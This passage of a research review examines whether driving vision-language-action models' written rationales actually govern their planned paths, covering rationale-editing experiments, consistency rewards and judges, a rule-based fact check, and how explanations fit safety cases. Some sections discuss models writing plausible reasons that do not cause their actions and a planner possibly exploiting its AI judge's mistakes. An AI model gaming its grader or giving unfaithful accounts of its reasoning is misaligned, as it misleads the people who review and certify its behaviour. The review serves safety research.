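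A further test on OmniDrive's data compared the paths planned by a model trained with counterfactual text and one trained without it. In scenes where the recorded car moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained without the text also planned to move that far in 18.9% of cases, and the model trained with it in 5.6%. OmniDrive's data come from nuScenes, where driving straight on already earns a low average error, so better scores after training on such explanations might come from planning straighter paths. However, the sideways measure also counts following a bend, and a car that plans to take a bend more slowly moves less far sideways, so part of the drop could come from a change in speed.

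These results come from small models, most of which choose from three actions, and Oh and Lee caution that the findings may not carry over to specialised driving models. OmniDrive's planning module does not receive the written reasoning, so the effect on its paths must come from how training changed the shared network, not from the words the model writes while it is running.

### Why the studies disagree

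The clearest conflict concerns Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues at KAIST measured average shifts of up to 0.64 metres in its path when they changed its rationale, but *CausalDriveBench* found no visible effect. The difference in scale could explain this. The KAIST figure is an average over 349 events, which can include many where nothing happens, and the single scene in *CausalDriveBench* may be a similar case. *CausalDriveBench* also judged the effect from drawings of paths tens of metres long, where a shift of 0.64 metres would be hard to see.

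Architecture alone does not explain how strongly a written decision affects the path. AutoVLA has the most direct route from words to path, yet it responds less to a changed decision than Alpamayo 1.5 does. Swapping in another scene's decision moves Alpamayo R1's path by 2% of the camera effect and Alpamayo 1.5's by 14%. According to Manalu and colleagues, these two models share one design and differ only in 1.5's additional reinforcement learning, so the training accounts for the difference in this pair.

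The studies also differ on how much images matter. Swapping them barely affected the scores of the DriveMind model, while blanking them moved the paths of the four KAIST models by 2.4 to 3.3 metres. The gap comes partly from the models, since Song and colleagues trained theirs on data in which the priors nearly determined the path. It also comes partly from the measure, since a path in an easy scene can move by two metres without hitting anything or losing many points.

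A shared measure would settle much of this. For each edited rationale, researchers could record whether the path changed in the direction the new words call for, lengthwise for braking and sideways for steering, and how large the change was compared with what it would be if the model fully followed the rationale. Reporting every scene instead of an average would show whether a model follows its rationales sometimes or never. Manalu and colleagues already have a label for every edited decision and the resulting paths, so they could compute the direction of the changes without new runs.

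## Attempts to make written reasons govern the path

Editing a rationale often moves the planned path only slightly, so some researchers have tried to link the path more closely to the rationale. One approach is to train the model until its rationale and path agree. Another is to leave the planner unchanged and add a fixed rule that rejects any path contradicting a written statement about the scene.

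### Rewarding agreement between words and path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its model of the same name, describes a reward for agreement between the written rationale and the planned path. Software converts the path into simple manoeuvres such as braking or steering left, looks for the intended manoeuvre in the rationale, and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't interpret the rationale. A second reward comes from a large language model that grades each rationale from 0 to 5 against a reference rationale. NVIDIA tested both rewards on a small version of the model.

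| Reinforcement learning | ADE (m) | Rationale grade | Agreement with path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Grade only | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Grade and agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 |

When training rewarded only the rationales' grades, the grades rose but the rationales agreed less with the path. Adding a second reward, for agreement, raised agreement to 0.85, which is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained to increase what the score measures.

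*Drive the Thoughts* rebuilt the matching rules from NVIDIA's description and applied them to 100 pairs of rationale and path from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators had found a mismatch in 26 of the pairs. The rules had an F1 score of only 0.38 at detecting these mismatches, although NVIDIA's own version may work better. Language models used as judges scored 0.56 to 0.62 with the path alone and 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received the path's position relative to the lane. Without that position, a car following a bend can look as if it is changing lanes.

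Those 26 mismatches occurred even though, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), NVIDIA had trained Alpamayo 1.5 for consistency. The training may still have helped, since changing the decision moves Alpamayo 1.5's path further than Alpamayo R1's.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, used no such reward. Their model writes a timed list of manoeuvres, which it may then criticise and revise before generating the path. To see how much the list matters, they took a version without the criticism step and replaced its list with one derived from the human driver's recorded path. The error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 0.84 to 0.48 metres.

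This is stronger evidence than an agreement score because the team changed the words and measured the path. But it concerns the list of manoeuvres, not the reasons for them. Forcing the full model to produce a criticism in every scene raised the error from 0.77 to 0.93 metres, so written reasoning that influences the path can also make it worse.

### Better paths without better reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning improves a model's reasons along with its driving. They compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of an Alpamayo model, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 recorded clips. An annotator judged whether the two rationales differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The team then recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the human driver's.

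Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later checkpoint also had the better rationale. But it often improved where neither rationale fitted the scene, and even where the earlier checkpoint's rationale was better. When the two rationales were similar, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not they fitted. The team calls the link inconclusive, which is fair because some of these categories contain few clips. The comparison also counts a gain of a centimetre the same as a gain of a metre.

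### A chain of five links

Foutter and colleagues wanted training to reward the whole route from image to path, not only the final manoeuvre. Their planner writes its output in a fixed order:

1. a description of the scene
2. a justification that connects the scene to a manoeuvre
3. the manoeuvre itself, such as "yield, lane keeping"
4. a path of 24 points covering six seconds

They call such a planner mechanistically faithful if each step depends only on the one before it. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the camera image must have no other way to restore the original path.

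That definition is too strict for a real car. The words "lane keeping" do not describe the shape of the road, so a planner that drew its path from them alone could not follow a bend. A more realistic requirement would be that the written manoeuvre determines the type of path and the image determines its details.

Because testing the definition requires many interventions, the team settled for a condition they could check from the output alone. They compared five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. If every step followed from the one before, a perfect judge would find all five pairs consistent, so any inconsistency counts against faithfulness.

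Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, however. Suppose two planners approach a red light, and both write "the light is red, so stop" and stop. One used the sentence to choose its path, while the other copied its earlier braking and would have stopped whatever it wrote. Both planners are consistent on all five pairs, and only an intervention, such as changing the sentence to "the light is green", would distinguish them. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

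### Pinocchio as a training reward

Pinocchio, the judge in this system, is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. The team trained it on 40,000 examples in four equal groups: annotations by Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the planner's own outputs, examples with one part swapped for the corresponding part of another, and examples into which Gemini had written a contradiction. Gemini then labelled each example as consistent or inconsistent. On 250 held-out examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples) was 0.87 against Gemini's labels.

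The check on the link between description and justification differed from the one the paper describes. Gemini was told to compare the justification with the camera image and disregard the written description, so a justification could pass even if it had no connection to the description.

During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward is

reward = −ADE + Σ log P(pair is consistent) + format term

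where *P* is Pinocchio's probability for each of the five pairs, and the format term penalises output in the wrong layout. The logarithm makes one bad link expensive. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to −0.53. If four are 0.99 and one is 0.01, the sum is −4.65, although the average probability is still 0.79. The difference costs the planner as much as 4.1 metres of extra path error.

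The team trained planners on US recordings with different rewards and tested them on about 20,000 German scenes. Gemini judged the consistency.

| Reward | ADE (m) | All checks passed | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Grade against expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
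| Pinocchio and path error | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The reported gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences, from 57.5% and 43.4% respectively to 61.4%. On US scenes the smaller gain shrank to 2.4 points. Path error was slightly higher than with training on path error alone. The reward based on the expert's reasoning, which resembles NVIDIA's grading, also did better than Pinocchio on the two links that depend on what is in the image.

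To test rare situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini paint a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, into 66 German scenes. They compared each model's output before and after the edit, and Gemini judged whether the reasoning and the path both responded to the hazard and were consistent with each other. The Pinocchio planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, a reported 1.6-fold improvement. But that is about five scenes against three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

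The gap is wider when only the paths are judged, with the Pinocchio planner responding appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 15.4%. The edits changed only a front-camera frame, but Alpamayo normally also uses other cameras and earlier frames, so it may have received conflicting images. The test had no control edits and no repeated runs on unedited scenes to show how much the paths vary by chance.

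### How far a judge can measure faithfulness

Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also judged the planner trained with Pinocchio, so the planner may have scored higher partly because it learned to produce what Gemini accepts. The team compared Gemini with four people on 100 examples, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the link. That supports using Gemini to judge whether a sentence fits a path. But people did not rate the outputs of the finished planners, which were trained against a copy of Gemini's judgement and might have learned to exploit its mistakes.

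Even a perfect judge of this kind has access only to the image, the written reason and the path, not the computation that connects them, so it can measure whether the three are consistent but not whether the reason is faithful to that computation.

One of the team's comparison rewards comes closer to testing whether the path depends on the reasoning. For the "swapped reasoning" planner in the table, they replaced the reasoning with text implying another manoeuvre, and rewarded the planner if its original path became less probable. Gemini's consistency score was 43.9%, barely different from the 43.4% for training on path error. Either the reward failed to make the path depend on the words, or the judge could not detect that it had. Running the swaps on all the finished planners would show which. *CRoS* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It gives an extra reward for correct answers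 that depend more strongly on the written reasoning, and tests that dependence by scrambling the text.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training rationales from a rule-based planner. The planner chooses a path, and software turns the record of its active constraints and safety checks into text. This text accurately describes the planner, but a VLA that learns to imitate both the text and the path could still produce them through separate computations.

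### A fact check outside the planner

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, avoid this problem by applying a rule while the planner is in use. They froze an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, which proposes 32 paths and picks the one it scores highest. A separate vision-language model writes a sheet of facts about the present scene from three front cameras and the car's recent motion. Software then simulates how the car would follow each proposed path and removes the path if it breaks any of five clauses:

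- **Road edge.** No corner of the car may go more than 0.5 metres beyond the stated free width.
- **Road users.** The car must stay at least 0.5 metres from every listed road user, assuming that each keeps its stated velocity.
- **Oncoming lanes.** The car may not drive in a lane that the sheet lists as oncoming.
- **Red lights.** The car may not cross the stop line of a light that the sheet lists as red.
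- **Free distance.** The front bumper may go at most 3 metres past the stated distance to the first required stop.

The planner's highest-scoring remaining path wins. If every path breaks a clause, the original choice stands.

Suppose the planner scores path A at 0.9 and path B at 0.7. Path A continues for 30 metres and path B stops after 12. If the sheet lists a red light with a stop line 14 metres ahead, the rule removes A and the car follows B. A log can record the reason as "red light, stop line at 14 metres", and a reviewer can compare that with the recording.

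The team evaluated the rule on navhard, a difficult part of the NAVSIM benchmark that also scores the planner in simulated situations its own paths could lead to. To test whether any gain came from the content of the facts, they added two controls. One applied the rule with a fact sheet from a different scene. The other, the matched control, changed the path in the same frames as the fact check but took the planner's next-best path. The table gives scores out of 100, with 95% intervals for the gains.

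| Facts | Score | Gain over no check | Gain over shuffled facts | Gain over matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | | | |
| Written by the model | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact, from map and annotations | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.5) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The 2.0-point margin is the most informative figure for the model's facts, but its interval just includes zero, so the benefit of their content is plausible but unproven. The matched control is a demanding comparison because the facts determined which frames it would change. With exact facts, the margin is 3.6 points and clearly above zero, so correct facts can improve the driving. However, exact facts are available only in a test like this one, where a map and annotations supply them.

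The model's facts were often wrong or missing. On real images it found only 65% of red lights, and in 20% of the scenes that required a stop it stated that the road was clear. A missed red light doesn't trigger the rule, so the planner can drive through it without leaving a log entry. The rule changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40% of them. The stated facts may be true in some of the other frames, since a clause can be stricter than the simulator's test. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the gain over driving without the check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points.

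Jain and colleagues also fed the same facts to two learned components. One, which re-ranks the planner's paths, changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the researchers withheld the facts. So the facts influenced it, but it scored 35.5 with them and 36.7 without, and there was no way to tell which fact had changed a given choice. Both components scored below the unmodified planner, so a better design might still benefit from the facts.

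In a stronger system, with a new path scorer and a component that keeps successive plans consistent, the planner scored 51.8 on navhard without any facts. Using the free-distance clause to limit how far the path may go raised that score by only 0.3 points and lowered the score on ordinary scenes by 2.0. The limit helped in scenes where the original planner failed, but distances taken from other scenes helped about as much. The benefit seems to come from stopping earlier. Similarly, the GTRS planner scored better on safety after Motzkus and Bernhard made it more cautious.

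### What the log explains and what it leaves out

The fact check can give the true reason for a change in the path even when the change does not improve the driving, because the rule is fixed and the planner is frozen. The path changes only if a clause fails, and deleting the fact that made it fail restores the planner's original choice. The stated fact therefore causes the change, even if it is wrong about the road. If a path breaks two clauses at once, deleting one fact does not restore the original choice, so the log has to list every broken clause.

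This reason explains only why a path was rejected. In the example, it explains why the car did not follow path A, but not why the planner first preferred A, why it also proposed B, or why B ranked above the other paths that passed. The rule changed the chosen path in about a fifth of the 5,912 navhard frames, and for the rest the log contains no reason for how the car drove. A hazard that the fact sheet has no entry for, such as a police officer signalling traffic to stop, cannot trigger the rule.

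The facts also come from a neural network. If the sheet lists a red light as green, a reviewer can see the error, but finding out why the model made it would require the same saliency maps, probes and scene edits that researchers use on the planner.

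## Whether explanations count as safety evidence

The log from Jain and colleagues' fact check can show an engineer why a rule rejected a path. A regulator has to judge whether the car is safe enough for public roads, and a log entry helps with that only if an argument connects it to the car's overall safety.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in its context. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, for example "the planner yields to pedestrians at marked crossings in daylight". Below it, a strategy records how the engineers divided the claim into smaller ones, perhaps one for each type of crossing. Each branch ends either in evidence,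 such as test results, or in a diamond that marks unfinished work.

Another framework, Claims-Argument-Evidence, has the same components. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, earlier experience, testing and formal analysis as sources of evidence. Assurance 2.0, a newer method described in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), adds side claims, each of which justifies one step in the reasoning. If the evidence is 10,000 simulated crossings, one side claim is that simulated pedestrians move enough like real ones.

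Evidence for a claim can be irrelevant, leaving the claim as doubtful as before, or insufficient, supporting the claim but leaving more doubt than the risk allows. Jia and colleagues used explanations as evidence for a network in intensive care that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. To argue that the network relies on valid medical factors, they ranked its inputs by importance and checked the ranking against the literature and with clinicians. To argue that it is robust, they searched for changes to one patient's record that would flip the prediction, and found that at least five of the 25 inputs had to change. That result is relevant but covers only one patient, so they marked that part of the argument as unfinished.

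An explanation's relevance also depends on its purpose. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), Ward and Habli's template for arguing that a model is interpretable starts with the question of why the project needs interpretability.

### Nineteen tests from four documents

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, worked out what the existing rules for cars demand of an explanation. The four researchers, all NVIDIA employees, searched four documents for clauses that call for explanatory evidence:

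- **AMLAS**, guidance from York, divides the assurance of a machine-learning component into six stages.
- **ISO 26262** covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction.
- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in fog.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats explainability as a safety-related property.

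Some of these demands closely fit the problems of driving networks. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a network's decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. PilotNet's use of image distortions to steer is the kind of fault such an analysis should find.

Priyadershi and colleagues graded the strength of each demand as hard, soft or gap, but they do not define the grades or list which clause received which. Hard seems to mean a requirement, soft a recommendation, and gap a subject the document does not cover. The grades do not affect the scoring, so a recommendation can count as much as a requirement.

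They then turned the clauses into 19 tests spread over seven stages of a car's development and use. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which leads to an error that can spread through the system. The corresponding test is whether a method's output contains a directed path from an input condition to a hazardous behaviour.

### Why the type of output comes first

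The researchers scored six kinds of explanation on every test, giving 2 points if that kind of output could satisfy the test, 1 if it could partly satisfy it and 0 if it could not. The scores did not depend on how well anyone carried out the method.

SHAP, which the researchers call the most recommended method for automated driving, illustrates why they start with the type of explanation. It divides a prediction among the input features according to how much each contributes, and returns a ranked list. If low sun hides a pedestrian and the car therefore fails to brake, the list might rank "sun angle" first and "speed" second. It would not show that the sun caused the car to miss the pedestrian, or that missing the pedestrian caused it not to brake, and a more accurate ranking would not show these links either.

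The theory behind this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of question. Association is about what tends to occur together, intervention is about what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence of association cannot by itself answer a question about intervention. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and written rationales at the level of association.

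| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written rationale | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The researchers count two methods as causal: causal tracing and the structural causal model, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect. For each stage, they subtracted the best score among the other four methods from the best causal score and divided the difference by the maximum possible score. They call causal methods necessary at a stage if this lead is at least 30%. On the four tests for finding hazards, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best of the other methods, counterfactual explanation, scored 3, so the lead is (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%.

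| Stage | Tests | Lead of causal methods | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | 4 | 62.5% | none comes close |
| Setting safety requirements | 2 | none | SHAP is admissible |
| Managing data | 3 | 50% | none comes close |
| Developing the model | 1 | none | rationales lead |
| Verifying the model | 2 | none | SHAP and Grad-CAM are admissible |
| Monitoring on the road | 3 | none | rationales tie, with 4 points of 6 |
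| Investigating incidents | 4 | 50% | none comes close |

Admissibility is only the first requirement for a method. Rationales, for example, tie for first place in monitoring, but the alarm in *Lost in Fog* needs a clean run, which a car on the road does not have.

### How much depends on interpretation

The standards do not prescribe explanation methods, so the researchers had to interpret them. Where a clause calls for causal evidence, they take "causal" in Pearl's sense rather than the everyday engineering sense of a well-reasoned account. Where a clause calls for developers to identify weaknesses in the data, the researchers take this to include naming the conditions that the data cover too thinly. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

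The first choice, how strictly to read "cause-and-effect chain", matters most. An engineer who reads the phrase in its everyday sense could accept a well-supported written account of how low sun led to a missed pedestrian. The stricter reading has some support in ISO/PAS 8800, which lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But five of the 19 tests go beyond the wording of the clauses, and all five belong to the three stages where causal methods do best. They include two of the three tests at the data stage.

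The researchers also did the scoring themselves. Changing any single score by one step does not alter any of the three verdicts, but two such changes could reduce the lead to 25% for incidents and 17% for data, both below the threshold. The researchers plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and promise to downgrade any verdict those raters contest.

The rubric has no column for tests that remove an object from the scene and measure how much the planned trajectory changes. The closest entry is the counterfactual explanation, which only partly meets the causal-chain test because it shows one path at a time. But removing a pedestrian and rerunning the planner is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it measures the effect, as another of the hazard tests requires.

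Priyadershi and colleagues' own trial supports direct interventions. They used 1,996 recorded clips, each in a clean version and 39 corrupted ones, along with the output of an NVIDIA VLA. At their standard setting, the structural causal model linked only three of seven corruptions (brightening, darkening and noise) to shifts in the planned path. It missed fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. Comparing the clean clips with the corrupted ones did better, showing an effect for all seven. This comparison is an experiment, because the same clips were deliberately corrupted, although Priyadershi and colleagues call it correlational.

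In one clip, the car approached a stop signal in an artificially brightened image, and the path shifted sharply while the rationale stayed the same. SHAP ranked the brightening eighth among the possible causes. The structural causal model pointed to a later symptom, although it gets full marks on the rubric for telling root causes from symptoms. Across the benchmark, a classifier trained to name the corruption from its later effects was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% it would have scored by always guessing the most common corruption.

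### Explanations as part of the case

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods have a valuable role in a safety case but are "not sufficient in themselves". The best argument for giving them any role comes from *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which compares two networks for the ventilator task with almost equal accuracy, 86.5% and 87.1%. A method that scores each input's importance showed that one network gave almost no weight to age, gender and ethnicity, while the other gave noticeable weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, but a regulator who saw the comparison would have questions that the accuracy figures would not raise. Two planners with equal driving scores could differ in the same way if one relied on the car's own brake lamp.

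This argument depends on the importance scores being correct. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from German-speaking countries. Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether evidence meets a standard and assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation method can produce false evidence even when no one intends to deceive.

The York argument has branches that justify the choice of each method. But the justification for the importance scores rests on general advantages, such as coping with levelled-off outputs, rather than a test on the ventilator network. The clinicians' agreement shows that the ranking is plausible. The branch would be stronger with a test of faithfulness, such as planting a known cause in a copy of the network and checking that the method finds it, as Safaei and colleagues did for steering.

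### Interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges developers of high-stakes systems to build models that people can understand directly. Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, users can't trust the explanation or the model.

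An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. A second model that predicted from race could imitate the first model's results well and "explain" them by a factor the first never used.

Rudin also rejects the idea that understandable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved the predictions much more by interpreting the results, which led them to correct errors in the data.

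That evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful features, such as age or the number of past crimes. A camera image has no such features until a network extracts them. Rudin allows that some fields may need an opaque model, but had not encountered such a field, and expects that some interpretability can be built into vision systems. In the ventilator study, the opaque network had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the simple models, so a simple model can be much less accurate. Rudin could answer that the York team compared the models on a fixed dataset, without the repeated improvement that made the difference in New York.

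*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even models usually called interpretable need explaining. For cars, the choice between an interpretable system and an opaque one is also a matter of degree, because a fixed rule outside an opaque planner, like Jain and colleagues' fact check, makes one part of the system understandable.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to those that use a second model to imitate the first. In a removal test, the experimenter runs the planner itself on the original image and an edited one, so the result can be exactly right for that scene, but it does not cover other scenes.

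### Testing behaviour alone

Others think that good results on the road make explanations unnecessary. One expert in Fresz and colleagues' study suggested that certifiers may have to accept a system if its use is likely to reduce deaths and injuries. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a similar argument from medicine, where Watson and colleagues argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

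The comparison with human drivers makes this position attractive. Driving examiners judge candidates by watching them drive, without knowing how their brains work. Another interviewee, who has a background in neuroscience, added that the reasons people give afterwards are often not their actual motives, so demanding true reasons from a machine would set a standard that no human driver meets. Passengers also benefit more from a car that seldom crashes than from one whose crashes are easy to explain.

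The difficulty is how much testing the claim needs. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Suppose a regulator wants fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. To show that its network meets this limit, the developer would need about 300 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash. Averaging 50 km/h, 1,000 cars would have to drive nonstop for 250 days to cover that distance. If the developer then retrained the network, the record would, strictly speaking, apply only to the old version.

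*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a tradition that requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is considered infeasible for AI. A 2025 revision states that testing alone is insufficient where very high confidence is necessary. Explanations don't fill that gap, because a saliency map or a probe provides far less understanding than the tradition requires. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) concludes that assurance should aim at the safe use of AI rather than at safe AI. An independent emergency brake would fit that approach, because the argument for it need not depend on knowing why the planner failed.

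### Language in SimLingo's safety case

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator, follows typed instructions and comments on its driving. Their paper, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, tests how safety engineers treat the text a driving model produces.

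They began with a standard hazard analysis. It lists five functions, including reaching the destination, commenting on the current driving scenario, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They combined these with nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and asked what a dangerous instruction could do in each. They added "safe events", in which following the instruction is the right response.

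The result is two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts adequate ones. Both are based on the premise that language input can cause harm. For example, if a passenger types "reverse" while someone is standing behind the car, the safety case has to show that the car rejects the instruction.

SimLingo's commentary plays a much smaller part. It is one of the five functions, but the two patterns do not use it as evidence for why the car acted. Even a perfect result on that function would show that the commentary fits the scene, not that it gives the cause of the braking. Yu and colleagues mention that explanations can make passengers feel safer, which plausible explanations can do whether or not they are faithful, and they leave patterns for explainability to future work. Excluding the commentary from the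 evidence is sensible, because editing the rationales of other VLAs has had only a weak effect on their paths.

### "The planner brakes because of the pedestrian"

Take a planner that approaches a crossing at 10 metres per second. A pedestrian steps out and the planned speed drops to zero. A developer wants to include the claim that the planner brakes because of the pedestrian. Each kind of explanation would add something different:

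- **A saliency map** that highlights the pedestrian suggests what to test next but is weak support on its own.
- **A probe** that can read "pedestrian ahead" from the latent features makes the claim possible, but does not show that the planner uses the information.
- **A rationale** such as "slowing for the pedestrian" names a cause that reviewers can check against the scene and the path. If it had cited a parked van, they would have reason to doubt the claim. But a model can write a correct reason and brake for another one.
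- **A removal test** erases the pedestrian and runs the planner again. If it now plans to continue at 10 metres per second, and still brakes when the tester paints out an equal patch of road instead, the braking depended on the pedestrian.

Only the removal test directly checks whether the pedestrian caused the braking, but the other methods can expose problems with its result. If the car stops braking when the pedestrian is removed from the scene, but no probe can find the pedestrian in the network's features, the planner may be responding to something else that the edit changed, such as a shadow.

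A result in one scene is weak evidence about other scenes, so suppose the developer runs the test in 3,000 independent scenes, all in daylight, at marked crossings, with one adult pedestrian and no other reason to brake. A failure is a scene where the planner keeps braking after the pedestrian is removed. If there are no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or about 0.1%. One failure would raise it to about 0.16%.

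Even with that bound, if a fleet met a million such scenes a year, the planner could be braking for some other reason in up to about 1,000 of them. The bound also holds only if the scenes are independent. If all 3,000 came from 100 drives, and frames from the same drive nearly always gave the same result, the developer would effectively have about 100 tests and a bound of 3%.

The bound doesn't cover other kinds of scenes, such as night, heavy rain or a child running out between parked cars. If a tenth of the fleet's pedestrian encounters happened at night and the planner failed in a fifth of those, the overall failure rate would be at least 2%, even if the planner had passed every daylight test. It is also hard to tell which scenes are of the same kind. One of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees explained that ordinary software testing assumes a result for one input holds for a whole class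 of similar inputs, and that such classes are hard to find for a neural network. The planner may respond differently to two crossings that look alike to a person.

The claim also doesn't cover pedestrians for whom the planner fails to brake. Every removal test starts with a scene where the planner brakes, so 3,000 successes are no evidence about those pedestrians, and more removal tests wouldn't help. The safety case needs a separate claim about them, supported by ordinary tests of whether the car stops. The removal tests then help to justify extending the results of the ordinary tests to new crossings, since a planner that stops because of the pedestrian is more likely to stop at an unfamiliar crossing than one that stops because of the painted stripes.

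### Debugging, choosing tests and investigating crashes

Explanations can meet a lower standard when a wrong one would only waste some of an engineer's time. Fresz and colleagues' interviewees said explanations had helped them find errors and check whether a model's behaviour made sense during development, though some saw little role for explanations in certification. Jia and colleagues traced a network's predictions back to influential training examples. The results suggested that patients who had later needed their breathing tube put back were misleading the network, so the team left them out of the training data.

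Debugging also has the advantage that a fault is easier to prove than to rule out. One confirmed scene in which the planner brakes for its own brake lamp refutes the claim that it never does, while thousands of successful removal tests only put an upper limit on how often it brakes for the wrong reason. The saliency map or probe that led the engineer to the scene need not be reliable, as long as an intervention confirms the fault.

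Choosing test scenes has similar requirements. In NVIDIA's trial, SHAP placed the actual corruption among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases where the path shifted and the rationale did not. A tester could use such a list to decide which conditions to try first and then measure their effect directly. The tester couldn't use it to decide which conditions to skip, because it missed the corruption in nearly half of these cases.

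A crash investigation concerns a single event. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers would find explanations useful while driving, but suggest that being able to analyse incidents might justify using more powerful, less transparent models. Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, cite a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to examine automated driving decisions after an incident, and that cars should store key data from before, during and after it.

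McDermid and colleagues suggest a version of SHAP and counterfactual explanations for accident investigators, but under the NVIDIA rubric only causal methods count as the main evidence in an investigation. Investigators can use both by starting with a ranked list of possible causes and then testing each one on the planner. For these tests they need the exact version of the network, the camera images and the ego status. They also need any random seed, because a planner that samples its paths may not otherwise produce the same path again.

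Suppose a car crashed because it failed to stop for a cyclist, and the planner does stop when investigators erase the glare on the wet road from the recorded images. If control edits of the same size leave the planned path unchanged, the investigators have shown that the glare was a cause of the crash. They can show this without showing that the planner is safe anywhere else. The manufacturer has to run new tests on other wet roads before it can claim to have fixed the fault.
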